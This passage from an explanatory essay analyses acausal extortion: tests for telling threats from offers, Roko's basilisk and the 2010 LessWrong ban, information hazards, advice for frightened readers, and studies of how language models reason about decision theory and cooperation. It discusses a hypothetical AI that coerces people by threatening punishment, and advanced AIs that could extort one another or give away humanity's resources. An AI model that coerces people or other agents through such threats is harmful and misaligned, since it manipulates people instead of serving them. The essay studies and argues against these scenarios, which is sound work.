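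*Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes Harry Frankfurt's alternative, the "subtraction baseline". Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is often unstable. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. If one subtracts the merchant, the customers have nothing to buy, so even the higher price is an offer. In the union example, one must still choose how much to subtract, since the members would presumably turn up for work as usual if there were no union, but nobody would turn up if there were no members.

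According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that different baselines are useful for different issues. This may suit a court, which can choose a baseline after hearing the facts. But a target that follows a refusal policy has to choose one beforehand, and threateners who know its choice can design their demands around it.

### What following through would cost

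Another test is based on the threatener's interests. Ellsberg (1968) observes in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would usually harm the threatener or be irrational. Under this test, a demand is a threat if carrying out the penalty would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never made the demand. If the test instead compared carrying out the penalty with backing down, it would miss the hypnotised boss's threat, because he can no longer back down.

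This test explains why the borrower should pay. Suppose the borrower owes $100,000, the house would sell for $80,000, and repossessing it would cost $15,000. The lender recovers $65,000 by repossessing and nothing by doing nothing, so it would repossess even if no borrower had ever been frightened into paying. But if the house would sell for only $10,000, the lender would lose $5,000 by repossessing, and the same letter would be a threat.

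The union is making a threat if its members would lose wages by striking and would strike only to win a raise. If they could earn more elsewhere, they are warning the company. The robber is usually making a threat, because a murder brings a more serious investigation than a theft. But if shooting a victim who resists would make it easier to take the wallet and escape, his demand is not a threat under the cost test.

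Reputation complicates the test, since a threatener may punish one target to impress the others. According to *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an extorter with twenty targets may want one of them to resist. If the crime boss had twenty mayors to threaten, he would lose 1 by punishing one of them and could gain up to 380 by keeping the rest in line. He would pass the cost test because the punishment helps him extort the other mayors.

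The obvious correction is to leave out anything the threatener gains by frightening other people, but this makes some imprisonment count as a threat. Suppose that holding a prisoner costs the state 50, prevents 30 worth of damage by the prisoner, and deters others from doing 40 worth. Imprisonment gains 20 overall but loses 20 without the deterrence, so the corrected test counts it as a threat. If the prisoner would have done 70 worth of damage, it is not a threat, because the state would imprison that person even without the deterrence.

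Readers of the post disagreed over a similar hypothetical case, in which Walmart turns down a supplier who asks for $10.50 and pays at least $11 to find and hire another, to become known for driving hard bargains. The post's writer considered this extortion because a small supplier cannot avoid dealing with a buyer that dominates the market. But an ordinary shopper who spends $6 on petrol to avoid a shop that overcharges by $5 does much the same thing.

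A simpler definition from game theory is that a threat is a conditional plan to harm both sides. This would make the mayor's own refusal a threat. Once the boss has made his demand, refusing leaves the mayor 90 worse off than giving in, and the boss 21 worse off if he follows through. *Factors of extortion scenarios* avoids this by treating retaliation separately, as an action that harms both sides but only in response to something harmful or uncooperative. It suggests that people accept retaliation and condemn extortion because the average person benefits from living where retaliation is possible. Laws that punish people for not helping in an emergency look like extortion if a selfish person would do nothing by default, but most people are better off with them. This is a sensible way to decide which practices a society should allow, but an individual target can't use it to work out which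 demands it can deter.

### If the target could not be influenced

Two neighbours play loud music, and each will turn it down for $10. One likes loud music, and the other plays it so that people will pay for quiet. The person next door has the same choice in both cases, to put up with the noise or lose $10, so a table of the payoffs would not show the difference. The neighbours differ in what they would do if nobody could ever be persuaded to pay, since the first would still play loud music and the second would stop.

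By the influence test, a penalty is a threat if the other party would drop it if it believed the target could not be influenced. Another test is whether a reputation for refusing helps or hurts the target. Being known to refuse all extortion helps because it attracts less extortion, while being known to refuse all trade hurts because it brings fewer offers. Since the reason for refusing is deterrence, the reputation test suits a refusal policy better than the others do.

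The test has to suppose that no one the other party might want to impress can be influenced. An extorter with twenty targets would still punish one who could not be influenced if the other nineteen could be. With that condition, the test treats the four cases as follows.

| Case | Compared with doing nothing | Cost of following through | If nobody could be influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | Threat | Threat, unless shooting helps him | Threat, unless he would shoot and rob the victim anyway |
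| Lender | Threat if the default starts after the loan | Not a threat if the house is worth recovering | Not a threat if the house is worth recovering |
| State | Threat | Depends on whether deterring others counts as a gain | Threat if punishment serves only to deter |
| Union | Threat if the default is working at the old wage | Threat, unless members have better jobs to go to | Threat, unless members would leave anyway |

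The tests differ most sharply on spite. Suppose someone who enjoys blowing up cars demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. This is a threat under the test that compares it with the bomber doing nothing, but closer to an offer under the other two, because the bomber would happily blow up the car anyway. Treating it more like an offer is useful, though it sounds perverse, because refusing will not deter this person. If the car is worth more than $10,000 and you can't call the police, you may as well pay.

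The influence test can classify a demand as a threat even when the person making it is in the right. Suppose one flatmate has always done all the housework and now refuses to do any more unless the other does half. The lazy flatmate would have been better off with a reputation for never doing housework, so the ultimatum looks like a threat. So does a police negotiator's warning to a kidnapper that officers will kill him if he harms a hostage. Most people would side with the hardworking flatmate and the negotiator, and a person who always refused demands that count as threats under the test would be very hard to live with.

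It is also unclear what it means to suppose that someone cannot be influenced. For example, a child is drowning and a passer-by will help only if you pay $1,000. The demand is a threat if the passer-by would have saved the child anyway on learning that you had no money, but an offer if the passer-by doesn't care about children. A threatener can therefore make its threats look like offers by becoming more callous.

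### Strangers with no history

The mayor and the boss live in the same city, with laws and habits that suggest what each would do if left alone. The parties to an acausal threat share no such background. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, describes a threat as a move that changes the conditions under which someone else decides. When two agents only model each other, neither makes a visible move, so there is no moment before the threat to use as a baseline.

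A natural default would be whatever the other agent would have done if it had never considered the target. This works for an agent that simply pursues its own goals. It works less well if someone designed the agent with bargaining in mind, because the agent's ordinary goals may already be part of a threat. Also, once the target has found the threat in its model of the other agent, it knows that the other agent did consider the target. To work out the default, the target must then suppose that a decision procedure gives an output that it doesn't give, and FDT has the same difficulty.

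Suppose a distant civilisation plans to build a road through a planet the target cares about. If the direct route costs 100 and a detour costs 103, the civilisation is making an offer when it agrees to take the detour in return for something worth at least 3. If the direct route costs 103 and the detour costs 100, it would take the detour anyway, so a plan to go through the planet unless it receives something is a threat. To tell the two apart, the target has to estimate the costs to within about 3% for builders it has never met. A threatener has reason to choose penalties like this one, which cost little to carry out and are easily mistaken for ordinary business.

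Even two willing traders may lack a sensible default. In an example from *Extortion and trade negotiations*, one person has food, the other has water, and both will die if they do not trade. Neither would let that happen, so "no trade" is an odd default to measure every proposal against. The post suggests that agreeing on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. Agents who cannot communicate would have to guess the same default independently.

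### The boulder puzzle

A driver swerves when a boulder rolls into the road. Refusing to swerve would deter nothing, because a boulder can't predict what the driver will do. The same is true of an animal too stupid to predict drivers. But a reader of Samin's essay on threats pointed out that this gives every threatener a reason to resemble a boulder. It could destroy its own ability to reconsider, avoid modelling its targets, or pass itself off as part of nature.

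An extortioner could also send an agent with no discretion. A company that does not want to give refunds can have customers deal with staff who have no authority to grant them. Schelling mentions lorries with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, which protects drivers from robbers. He also advises threateners to leave as little room for judgement as possible, so a well-made threat tends to resemble a machine. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that powerful AIs might make commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Human negotiators do this more crudely, by saying that they personally would be happy to agree but cannot answer for their army or their president.

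Samin answers with his distinction between natural and self-made boulders, and adds that a boulder made to influence drivers is still a threat even if its maker had no particular driver in mind. Another reader made a similar point about delegation, arguing that the agent to respond to is whoever sent the boulder and benefits when people swerve, even though the boulder itself has no choice. By the same reasoning, tenants should pay their rent if the landlord would evict them to make room for someone who pays, and not just to frighten them.

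With this reply, the driver knows what to look for, but it is often unclear how a boulder got there. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who accidentally captures an adulterous couple in the background of a picture and charges them a fee to suppress it. Another photographer might deliberately work where couples meet in secret. In a third version, nobody does this deliberately, but photographers who work elsewhere cannot make a living and change jobs, so only those near the couples are left. No one in that version has planned a threat, but fewer photographers would be there if couples never paid.

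Evolution can produce threats in this way too. A frog's poison does little for a frog that has already been eaten, and it presumably takes resources to make. The trait persists because predators leave poisonous frogs alone, so by Samin's reasoning it might count as a boulder made to influence them. But a predator that refused to be influenced would die, and frogs would take many generations to respond. Knowing why a danger exists is therefore not enough to justify refusing to be influenced by it if whatever produced it cannot respond in time.

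A driver who cannot tell the two kinds of boulder apart has to consider how common each is. Suppose that swerving costs 1, as in the game of Chicken, and a collision costs 100. Let *n* be the number of natural boulders the driver meets, and *k* the number that others would send if the driver were known to swerve. Swerving every time costs *n* + *k*. If never swerving would deter all the artificial boulders, it costs 100*n*. Never swerving is better only when

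*n* + *k* > 100*n*, that is, when *k* > 99*n*.

The driver should therefore swerve unless artificial boulders would outnumber natural ones by more than 99 to 1.

### What mistakes cost

A target that mistakes an offer for a threat loses what it would have gained by accepting. If Parfit's dying traveller treated the driver's $1,000 price as extortion, he would refuse to pay and die in the desert. A borrower who mistakes the lender for an extortioner loses the house. The damage is greater when both parties make this mistake, because each then feels obliged to punish the other, as with the AIs that locked in different definitions of bullying.

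A target that mistakes a threat for something else pays the demand and also encourages more threats. If the mayor refuses every threat the test detects, a test that misses 5% of disguised threats still leaves the crime boss slightly ahead, since he breaks even at one success in 21. If the disguise costs him an extra 2, he gains only when

20*d* − (1 − *d*) − 2 > 0,

where *d* is the chance that the disguise works. He then needs *d* to be above 3/21, or about 14%. Making disguises expensive may therefore help the mayor more than a slightly sharper test would.

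Suppose the mayor also receives ten genuine offers a year, each worth 5, that look just like disguised threats. Accepting them all brings in 50. If refusing would deter every disguised threat, accepting is worthwhile only while it attracts fewer than five of them, since the mayor loses 10 to each. Some of the apparent threats may also be natural dangers, and the mayor loses 90 more by refusing to give in to one of these than by giving in, as much as nine threats would take. But giving in does not make natural dangers more common, as it does threats.

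## Whether humans can be threatened this way, and the risk of discussing it

A target needs a policy on acausal threats only if it can be threatened this way. The crime boss can write the mayor a letter, but an acausal threatener can rely only on what the target works out about it. Yudkowsky has argued that no human can work out enough for this to succeed. If he is right, people don't need ignorance, pledges or an unusual decision theory to be safe from acausal threats.

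### Yudkowsky's 2014 statement

In Roko's scenario, a future AI punishes people who knew about the dangers facing humanity and did too little about them. Yudkowsky responded to the scenario on Reddit in 2014, and the LessWrong moderator Raemon quotes the response at length in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*.

As with the two agents who live at different times, the most obvious obstacle is that the AI gains nothing by punishing people afterwards. Yudkowsky doesn't think this is decisive, because it relies on CDT. He and others reject CDT's conclusion that rational agents always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and most of their arguments against it also cast doubt on this obstacle.

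The AI would also do better by bluffing, and a target would need very strong knowledge of the AI to rule this out. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail even if they tried. Two AIs might manage it, but he saw no reason for a person to put in that much effort just to give a blackmailer a motive to follow through.

The threat formula can be adapted to show why this knowledge matters. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a person gives in if the AI really would punish a refusal, and *p*₀ the probability that the person gives in if it is bluffing. As before, *G* is the gain from success and *L* the cost of carrying out a failed threat. A bluff costs nothing, since there is no message to send, so a real threat is better for the AI only when

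(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*G* > (1 − *p*₁)*L*.

If the person cannot tell a real threat from a bluff, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the left side is zero. The AI then has no reason to punish anyone, however likely the person is to give in. With the crime boss's payoffs, someone who gives in to real threats 10% of the time would have to give in to bluffs less than 5.5% of the time to make real threats worthwhile. The ability to tell which AIs would carry out their threats would therefore expose a person to punishment, but fear alone does not.

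A commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI would not punish people if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. It might, if it lost little enough by punishing them. In the same example, if *L* were 0.001 instead of 1, a difference of 0.0045 percentage points between *p*₁ and *p*₀ would be enough to make punishment worthwhile. The reassurance therefore depends mainly on people's behaviour having no connection with what the AI would do.

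Raemon gives a good reason to think there is no connection between the threat a person imagines and what a future AI would actually do. Making a specific, conditional deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, and Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying. A person who vaguely imagines a future AI has made up the demand and the penalty, or taken them from somebody else's story, and would imagine the same thing even if every AI that will ever exist were harmless.

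Learning decision theory does not change this. Another commenter points out that someone can understand a decision theory in depth without using it to make decisions. A person who has read about FDT still decides much as before and still can't read the AI's code.

### The case that humans might be exposed

An April 2026 LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, acknowledges that most people on the forum disagree with it but argues that their reasons are inconclusive. Readers downvoted the post, but its main replies to those reasons deserve an answer because frightened readers often raise similar ones.

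The post suggests that an AI could use fewer resources by carrying out punishments in only a small, randomly chosen share of the universes in which it might exist. This would reduce *L*, but it would not help people tell a real threat from a bluff. The post also notes that many people remain disturbed despite reassurance, and treats this as a sign that the threat would work. But disturbed people may not do what the AI wants, and their distress does not depend on whether any AI would punish them.

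Another LessWrong user had argued that many possible AIs might compete to influence humans, and that nobody could sensibly choose which to obey, especially if the others threatened anyone who obeyed a rival. The post replies that AIs skilled in acausal reasoning could coordinate. Even if they can, a human would still have to find out what they had agreed, and they might equally agree to forbid extortion, as Critch's idea of acausal normalcy suggests.

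The last worry raised in the post is that such norms might protect only minds that can take part in acausal dealings, which would leave humans out. But if humans cannot take part, they also cannot respond to what the AI would actually do, so threatening them would be pointless.

### When both sides are AIs

The first commenter on Raemon's post agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. The commenter worries about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values, because two advanced AIs might know enough about each other for threats to work. The commenter thinks fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that humans probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.

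People could lose a great deal this way even if nobody threatened them directly, because an AI acting for them might give away their resources. Manifund's *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal for a research team, argues that even an AI that shares human values could lose all of humanity's resources by handling acausal interactions badly, and that handling them well could multiply the value humanity creates. The proposal also argues that the work cannot wait for better AI assistance, since early choices may determine which decision theory later AIs follow. The applicants have a reason to stress urgency because they are seeking funding, but there is some evidence that training can affect a model's views on decision theory.

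*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. In 1,000 samples taken after training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT was the correct theory. When it favoured another theory, it usually chose FDT or UDT. A model may not act on its stated opinions, but if Kimi did, this change would make it more likely to give in to credible threats and less likely to carry out its own.

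Whether AIs could threaten each other acausally also depends on how well they predict each other. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines such prediction in acausal interactions between agents whose interests partly conflict.

In a comment on related work, Chan distinguishes willingness to cooperate at a distance from the ability to do so. Some recent models think about superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike will choose alike, and this seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. Cooperation between different models requires further, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model that assumes others reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 has this weakness.

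A model with the same weakness could judge threats poorly. If it assumed that every threatener would follow through, it would give in to bluffs. Threateners would then have no reason to carry out any punishment, but the model would still lose whatever it conceded.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theoretic scenarios. It found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy seemed correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. It also forecast models' behaviour using only 5 to 10 scenarios for calibration, and these forecasts accounted for about 51% of the variation in behaviour on average and 70% at best.

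An acausal threatener would have a harder task, because it could not first watch the target play even one game. It also could not safely assume that the target reasons as it does. In the same study, an identical instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different families of models.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. These models apparently do not treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do unless something suggests a correlation. For now, they look like poor partners for acausal trade and poor targets for acausal threats. This should not much reassure the commenter, who was worried about advanced AI, because more capable models may predict each other much better.

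### What kind of hazard the idea is

Even if no acausal threat can work on a human, reading about one can do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition can cover the spread of a mistaken argument, because it is true that someone made the argument. Bostrom gives the example of Bob, who does whatever a certain scripture says but does not yet know that it tells people to drink sea water. Learning this true fact about the scripture could harm him. Similarly, it is true that Roko proposed a threat, and learning this can frighten someone even if the threat would never work.

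Several of Bostrom's types of hazard apply here, but some of them only if a threat could really work.

| Type of hazard | How it could arise from acausal threats | Does it need a threat that works? |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment hazard:** information weakens someone's ability to commit | A target that has learned of a threat can no longer rely on ignorance | Yes |
| **Knowing-too-much hazard:** knowledge makes someone a target | A threatener punishes only those who knew about it | Yes |
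| **Idea hazard:** a general idea is dangerous without the details | Someone turns a threat that fails into one that works | Yes, or one that somebody could repair |
| **Attention hazard:** discussion makes a known idea more prominent | More people try to repair the threat, or become afraid of it | Only for the first of these harms |
| **Psychological reaction hazard:** information causes distress | Readers become frightened or have nightmares | No |
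| **Distraction hazard:** information holds attention against a person's will | Readers cannot stop thinking about the threat | No |

Bostrom uses blackmail to explain commitment hazards. A blackmailer has no power over his target until she learns that he has incriminating information about her. This fits the crime boss well but a human reader of Roko's post badly, because the reader learns only what somebody imagined an AI might do.

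The distress is real, though. Roko mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Bostrom notes that a vivid description can set off reactions that a dry one does not. Those reactions may include distress, which is a good reason to give Roko's scenario only in outline.

Researchers may also avoid studying acausal threats because the subject makes them look foolish. Bostrom calls this a signalling hazard, in which able academics avoid topics that attract cranks and important questions go unstudied. If advanced AIs will be able to threaten each other, the lack of research could eventually do more damage than nightmares about acausal threats.

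### The 2010 ban

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and the discussion beneath it in July 2010 and banned the topic from LessWrong. He said at the time that he wanted to prevent nightmares and avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail.

The Alignment Forum reprints Eliezer Yudkowsky's later explanation of his response to Roko's post. He was shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had immediately published it. Yudkowsky did not believe that Roko was right, but he feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work. The likelihood did not matter to him, because he thought nobody could benefit from reading about it. He also said he had been very foolish to yell at Roko and delete the post.

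The ban lasted about five years, and it made the idea famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor on the website RationalWiki inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong's users accepted Roko's argument. Most of those who discussed it had rejected it, but the ban kept them from explaining this on their own forum. RationalWiki's account grew into a separate article and was the main source on the affair for several years. Its editors mistakenly thought Roko had meant to promote Yudkowsky's AI project, which he had been criticising.

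The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in 2014. The same year, the magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and reported that at least some LessWrong members believed in everything it required. According to the Alignment Forum, people who said LessWrong took the basilisk seriously offered no evidence except the moderators' actions. Gwern, a longtime LessWrong user, said only a few members seemed to take it very seriously. In 2015 the singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video.

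Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because secrets are attractive and an adversary may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he found rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The Alignment Forum draws a similar lesson from the basilisk but warns against concluding too much from one unusual incident. Successful suppression also leaves few traces, so the famous failures may make suppression look less effective than it is.

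### Whether to explain the defence

Anyone who explains why a threat fails has to describe the threat. Yudkowsky wrote his 2014 statement with some reluctance, because pointing out an obstacle might help somebody find a way around it. He said there were other obstacles that he would not discuss, in case his reasoning had a flaw. This is a sensible precaution against an idea hazard, but undisclosed reasons do not reassure a frightened person, and mentioning them may make the fear worse. Saying nothing also does harm, as it did during the ban, when people heard about the threat elsewhere and did not hear the objections.

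Yudkowsky's argument for silence depended on there being no benefit to anyone in reading about the idea. That was much more plausible in July 2010, when hardly anyone had heard of it, than after xkcd and Slate had mentioned it. An explanation can now help people who are already afraid. Suppose it calms 10% of the readers who arrive worried and upsets 1% of those who have never heard of the idea. If *w* is the share of readers who arrive worried, the explanation reduces the number of worried people when

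0.10*w* > 0.01(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* > 1/11, or about 9%.

A page that people find by searching for the basilisk may well meet this condition. An article for a general audience probably would not, though its readers might have other reasons to want to know about the subject. Bostrom adds that when partial information causes the harm, the best response may be to provide more information. This applies to someone who has heard the threat but not the objections. Bostrom also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist.

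Publicity affects the three refusal policies differently, and it does most damage to the policy of not modelling extortioners. Even a warning not to think about distant blackmailers draws attention to them, and Yudkowsky gave this warning in capital letters on a public forum. The damage is small for humans, because a person has almost no chance of modelling a threatener accurately, however many articles they read. An AI that reads the same articles may be much better able to do so, which is a problem for the proposal that AIs should not model distant minds.

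A commitment never to give in has to be made public unless the threatener can predict it. Persuading many people to refuse can also protect all of them from threateners who can't tell targets apart. But anyone who hears a pledge to refuse threats learns that threats are possible. When the mayor livestreams a session with the hypnotist, everyone watching finds out that somebody may have damaging secrets to use against the mayor.

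Updateless refusal does not require secrecy or an announcement if the threatener predicts well. Publicity matters mainly while people are designing agents that refuse this way, because the designers have to discuss threats with one another to find out whether the theory works.

### Advice for frightened readers

Raemon writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators meet a new user worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. Other users used to explain why there was no need to worry, and the new user would reply with a special case the explanation had not covered. Raemon came to think that no amount of explanation really satisfies people in this state. They are often caught in a loop where each attempt to settle the question keeps the anxiety going.

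One commenter on the post had been thinking about the subject for about ten months. They had recently read several pages, including Raemon's, to confront the fear, but still felt stuck. They worried most that they had already thought about it in too much detail, although they said they had imagined only some general characteristics of an AI, an alien or a human.

Raemon argues that if thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous, people should stop, and if it isn't, worrying is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out the possibility that the danger is real and more thought would reveal a useful precaution. But finding one would require knowing what a particular AI wanted and what it would really do. Humans don't know this, which is also why the threat does not work on them.

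Raemon advises finding something else interesting to think about, and looking after sleep, exercise, food and friendships. Someone who finds exercise difficult could start with a ten-minute walk. It may also help to ask a friend for one or two conversations, preferably in person or by video, to understand the problem well enough to move on. Limiting the number of conversations makes it easier for the friend to agree.

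People with persistent, intrusive worries should consider seeing a therapist, and should ask a psychiatrist whether they have depression or an anxiety disorder. Raemon guesses that in more than 30% of cases lasting over a month, the person has one of these conditions and needs medical treatment for it. One commenter added that a therapist can help with anxiety about acausal trade without understanding the concept.

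Raemon also suggests reading about acausal normalcy, as a calmer way to think about the subject, but the person who had worried for ten months found that it made things a bit scarier. Raemon describes all this advice as first guesses, having never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. However, Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, do not worry about extortion and mostly get on with their daily lives.

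Some commenters disliked being told to move on without an answer to the philosophical question. One suggested a better reason to move on: many questions would matter a great deal if anyone could make progress on them, but it is reasonable to leave them alone when nobody can. Some readers might hope to help solve the problem of threats between AIs. Raemon compares this to texting a former partner at two in the morning, which is probably a good idea only once you no longer want to so badly.

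The arguments imply that someone who is frightened now does not need to obey anything or take any precautions. Reading about Roko's scenario, or worrying about it for months, does not give a person the knowledge that an acausal threat would need. They can set the argument aside without answering every variation of it. If the fear continues, a doctor or therapist is more likely to help than more reading about decision theory.
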